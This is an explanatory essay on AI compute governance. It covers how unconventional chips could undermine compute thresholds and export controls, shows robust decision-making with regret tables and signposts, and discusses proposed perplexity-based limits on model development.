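Lawmakers wrote rules based on the number of operations used to train a model, because computing power is easy to measure. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behavior. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and also counts operations on whole numbers. A US executive order of October 2023 used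 $10^{26}$ too, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

US export controls classify chips partly by speed. Officials multiply a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The rules of October 2023 required a license to export any chip scoring 4,800 or more to China. In January 2026 the US government began to consider such licenses case by case for chips, including the H200, that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

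A chip can score low and still be very useful for AI. Taalas's HC1, the chip with one model built in, carries out about 272 trillion operations a second when it generates 17,000 tokens a second with 8 billion weights. If that is close to its peak, and officials count its weights as six-bit numbers, it scores about 1,600. That is a tenth of the H200's score, although HC1 is more than ten times as fast for a single user. A limit on memory bandwidth would not cover it either, because it doesn't fetch its weights from separate memory chips. HC1 can run only one small model, so this gap in the rules matters little today, but the gap arose without any new physics.

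Detecting a training run depends on the physical size of the computing facility it needs. Training a model with $10^{25}$ operations takes about 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, if they run at 40% of their peak speed, and the chips alone draw about 2.3 megawatts. With chips a hundred times as fast for the same power, 32 could do the same training in the same time on 23 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

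*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, summarizes the same research as Sastry and colleagues' report and accepts that better hardware makes computing power harder to detect and restrict. It argues that the developers with the most chips will probably still build the most capable models, so governments can go on regulating the leaders. That works for rules about whoever is ahead, but it doesn't help with a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability, such as a model that can design a pathogen, because more people can afford to train such a model every year. Some specialized models already take little computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations.

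Fixed compute thresholds would go out of date even if CMOS were never replaced. Heim and colleagues report that the computing power used to train notable AI systems was doubling every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, and a threshold meant for a handful of models soon covers dozens. They recommend building regular reviews into the rules.

The small number of suppliers may be the most fragile of the four advantages. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC makes most leading AI chips. Optical circuits are hundreds of nanometers wide, which means that much older factories can produce them. But Lightmatter's photonic processor also contains 50 billion ordinary transistors, so the company still depends on the usual suppliers.

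### What counts as an operation?

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as an operation on numbers that computers typically store as an integer scaled by a power of a fixed base. An analog memory array contains no such numbers. It computes with voltages and conductances, and an array of 128 by 128 cells performs the equivalent of 16,384 multiplications and about as many additions in one step. An auditor could record that step as roughly 32,768 operations, as 256 conversions between digital and analog signals, or, reading the law literally, as no operations at all. The auditor would also have to decide whether a multiplication accurate to about four bits should count as much as one accurate to 16 bits.

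One way out is to count the mathematics instead of what happens on the chip. If a network has $N$ weights and a developer trains it on $D$ tokens, the number of operations is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network processes a token, and in about four more operations when the training method works out how to adjust the weights. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$, just under the EU threshold. The European Commission's guidelines of 2025 accept an estimate of this kind as well as one based on the chips used. The threshold would therefore keep its meaning if somebody trained an ordinary network on analog hardware. Regulators would lose something else, the ability to check a developer's figure against the number of chips it owns.

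Operations are harder to count on spiking chips, because their number depends on the data. A spiking network with a billion connections might need ten time steps for each calculation. If an input makes 5% of the neurons spike in each step, the chip performs half a billion additions. If a busier input makes 20% spike, it performs two billion. A GPU that simulated the same network without skipping the silent neurons would perform ten billion. The same training run could therefore reach the EU threshold or only a twentieth of it, depending on how operations are counted.

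Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, conclude that thresholds based on computing power are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware. Their main measured example, IBM's NorthPole, is weak support for this because it uses no spikes and its operations are easy to count. Their better argument is that some neuromorphic chips keep adjusting their connections while in use, so training has no end at which to add up the operations. Two copies of the same product also gradually become different, so an inspector who approved one copy could not be sure about the others.

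This problem isn't urgent, because the thresholds apply to training and most of the unusual chips on sale run models that were trained on conventional hardware. It would quickly become urgent if a developer trained a large model on analog or spiking chips and it performed as well as models trained on conventional hardware.

### Testing policies instead of forecasting

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires a probability for each outcome, but people facing deep uncertainty cannot agree on those probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a method, now known as robust decision making, that starts with a policy instead of a forecast. Analysts take a policy, such as rules on AI chips, and look for the futures in which it would fail and for changes that would prevent the failure.

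1. Planners list the policies they could adopt, the quantities they don't know, and what they would count as success. They also build a model that connects these. The unknowns might include the energy per operation in 2040 and the number of companies able to make competitive hardware.
2. A computer tries every policy in every combination of the unknowns. With five unknowns and four possible values for each, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ futures, so three policies need 3,072 runs. Nobody has to say how likely any future is.
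3. For each run, the planners calculate the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy in the same future.
4. They look for what the bad futures have in common. Chip-based rules might fail mainly when more than 20 companies can make the hardware, almost regardless of how fast it is.
5. They change the policy to deal with that weakness and run everything again. When every further improvement in one future costs something in another, they put the trade-off to the people who have to decide.

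If $U(a,s)$ is the payoff of policy $a$ in future $s$, the regret is

$$R(a,s) = \max_{a'} U(a',s) - U(a,s).$$

The RAND researchers used the example of a century of economic growth and pollution. Each policy they fixed in advance did badly in some plausible futures. The most robust policy set near-term pollution targets but relaxed them if they proved too expensive.

American water agencies have since used the method to plan for droughts. It is hard to say whether it leads to better results than ordinary planning, because the plans take decades to play out.

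### Three policies in three futures

An invented example shows how the calculation works. A government can rely on chip-based rules, on tests of what each model can do, or on a mix of the two. In the first future, AI continues to run on silicon chips. In the second, a new paradigm arrives, but only the same few factories can make the hardware, so officials can still track it even though counting its operations is no longer very informative. In the third, many companies in many countries can make the new hardware. Payoffs run from 0 to 10, with regrets in brackets.

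| Policy | Silicon continues | New paradigm, same few factories | New paradigm that many can make | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-based rules | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | 0 (6) | 6 |
| Capability tests | 6 (4) | 6 (1) | 6 (0) | 4 |
| Mix | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 (1) | 2 |

Capability tests have the same payoff in every future because they don't depend on the hardware. They score below chip-based rules in the first future because a regulator can apply them only once there is a model to test, and they may miss something the model can do. The mix has the smallest maximum regret, so a planner who wants to avoid a large mistake would choose it. A planner who looked only at the worst payoff would choose capability tests, which never score below 6.

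Someone willing to use probabilities may disagree with both. Let $p$ be the chance that silicon continues, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected payoff is $3 + 7p$ for chip-based rules, $6 + 2p$ for the mix and 6 for capability tests. Chip-based rules come out ahead of the mix when

$$3 + 7p > 6 + 2p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.6.$$

The threshold changes if the other two futures are not equally likely. It rises to 71% if any new paradigm would certainly be one that many producers could make, and falls to 33% if it would certainly come from the same few factories. Who could make a new kind of chip can therefore matter as much to this decision as whether one arrives.

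### What the answer depends on

Evidence from past devices suggests that the chance of another technology completely replacing CMOS in AI by 2043 is no more than a few percent. At $p = 95\%$, chip-based rules have an expected payoff of 9.65 and the mix 7.9. Hedging would then lower the expected payoff by 1.75 points, which is a lot for protection against something so unlikely. For the mix to be the better choice, the payoff of chip-based rules in the third future would have to be about −70 instead of 0, a loss seven times as large as the whole benefit of a good policy.

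Some people do expect harm on that scale from uncontrolled AI. The 95% may also be too high for this purpose, because the rules could fail long before CMOS disappears. They would fail if someone used a new kind of chip to train even one dangerous model that no regulator knew about.

The result also depends on which futures and policies the planners include. If they leave out the third future, the largest regrets are 1 for chip-based rules, 4 for capability tests and 2 for the mix, so chip-based rules become the best choice. Suppose they instead keep all three futures and add a policy designed only for widely available new hardware, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 12. Nobody would choose it, since its largest regret is 10. But it raises the best possible payoff in the third future to 12, so the largest regret becomes 7 for the mix and 6 for capability tests, and capability tests become the best choice.

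Simulating thousands of futures instead of three makes it harder to leave out an awkward one, and planners can invite critics to add their own. But a computer varies only the quantities that somebody put into the model. A team modeling AI hardware in 2003 would probably have varied clock speeds and transistor sizes and left out graphics cards for games.

A more basic objection is that the method still depends on probabilities but hides them. Planners who include a future in which many companies make photonic chips, but leave out one in which computers run on living cells, have already judged the first likely enough to matter. Comparing the largest regrets also gives a very unlikely future the same influence as a likely one. The RAND researchers have a good reply: they bring in probabilities at the end, as thresholds. In the example with equal odds for the other futures, two officials who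 put silicon's chance of continuing at 75% and 95% should make the same choice despite their strong disagreement, because both estimates are above the 60% threshold.

A government that hedges by adopting the mix gives up two of its ten points every year in the future most people expect, and it needs staff for two systems. It could reduce both burdens by preparing the second system without running it, and switching only when there is good evidence that the first has begun to fail.

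### Signposts, triggers and warning time

RAND had worked on plans of this kind for the US Army. In a method James Dewar and colleagues published in 1993, planners identify the assumptions a plan depends on and, for each one, choose a signpost, an observable quantity to monitor. In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave added triggers, the signpost values at which a prepared action starts.

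London's flood defenses are the best-known working example. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, officials monitor sea level and other indicators and can bring work forward or postpone it, so the plan doesn't depend on a single sea-level forecast. The 2023 version calls for a decision by 2040 on how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier, which leaves 30 years to plan and build the new defenses by 2070.

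An AI plan could use signposts like these. The trigger values are illustrative.

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators can count the operations used in training | The best model trained mainly on analog or spiking chips | It matches a digital model trained with $10^{24}$ operations | Require capability tests for models trained on such hardware |
| The export formula identifies the most useful chips | Speed and cost of unrestricted chips on a large, current model | One of them beats a restricted chip | Add measured performance to the formula |
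| Only a few factories can make competitive chips | Companies selling competitive AI hardware made without ASML's most advanced machines | Three independent companies | Stop relying on export controls alone |
| Large training runs are visible | Power needed for $10^{25}$ operations in 90 days | Under 100 kilowatts | Require developers to report training directly |

In the invented example, suppose that preparing the tests and monitoring the signposts takes half a point off the government's score in every future. If the warning always comes in time, the government scores 9.5 when silicon continues, 6.5 when it has to switch to the mix and 5.5 when it has to switch to capability tests. Its largest regret is half a point, far less than the mix's. But if the warning comes too late in the third future, the government scores −0.5, because it loses that half point and still fails to switch in time.

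A signpost is therefore useful only if

$$T_{\text{warning}} > T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}},$$

where the warning time runs from the moment the quantity reaches its trigger to the moment the old policy fails. Suppose chip-based rules stop working once new hardware supplies 16% of AI computing, the trigger is 1%, and the share doubles every year. Four doublings give four years of warning. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties for general-purpose models applied in August 2025, more than four years later. A government that started writing a new law at the trigger would be too late.

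One way to fix this is to lower the trigger to 0.25%. That would add two years, but it would also produce more false alarms, since many technologies that reach a small share of a market go no further. Shortening the response is usually better. The AI Act lets the Commission change the $10^{25}$ threshold, or add other measures, without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. If the Act had set the threshold permanently, the same change could have taken years.

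Physical construction gives some of the longest warnings. TSMC's Arizona factory took more than three years, so a new factory for an unfamiliar device would be hard to miss. But this warning is least useful in the scenario that would most weaken chip-based rules, where many companies can make the new hardware. In that case, existing factories can probably make it, so no one would need to build a new one.

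### A yardstick that ignores the hardware

Officials would need fewer hardware signposts if they could measure the AI itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a shared measure of this kind. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage known as pretraining, and perplexity shows how well it does so. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of $p_i$, then over $n$ tokens

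$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. The formula doesn't include the hardware, so a language model would get practically the same score on a GPU as on a photonic processor that ran it accurately.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they understand their models' behavior well enough. In adaptive planning terms, perplexity is the signpost, the limit is the trigger, and the prepared action is to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he didn't say where the first limit should be. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. Constantin (2026) reports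 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't name a first limit either, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI also published its own scores, which are logarithms of perplexity. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for its newest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models, fits a trend to these scores. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If a limit were 0.05 below the current score, the old rate would give 27 months of warning and the new rate less than four. Hardly any government can pass a law in four months, so the response would have to be ready beforehand.

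The scores also don't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining and in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining score, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that their general capability scores are 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the pretraining scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ, although the models are almost three years apart. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have seen little progress in a period when AI improved greatly.

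Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, centered his December reply on this point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. He considers the score an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. A limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica, summarizing the reply, notes that a company waiting at the limit could also spend the time finding better training methods, so its next model might be a much larger advance.

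Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI progress. It compares 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If this applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75% of the original speed remaining. Ivanov isn't sure that it does. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

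Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a document into 250 tokens with an average score of 1.0, and another into 200 tokens with an average of 1.2. The second model looks worse, but its total is lower, at 240 against 250, so it predicted the document better. Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In his example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

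A rule based on perplexity doesn't depend on assumptions about chips, but it only works for models that predict text. Perplexity would not be a useful measure of a spiking chip that controls a drone, or of AlphaFold. Tests of specific abilities, such as finding flaws in software or planning an experiment, aren't limited to text predictors, and they also measure the gains from reinforcement learning. They take more work, and test writers have to replace them as models improve.

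None of these measurements can be made from outside. An inspector can see a data center, its power lines and its chip deliveries, but can test a model only after learning that it exists and getting access to it. If new hardware let somebody train a powerful model in an office building, regulators could not test its capabilities until they found the building.
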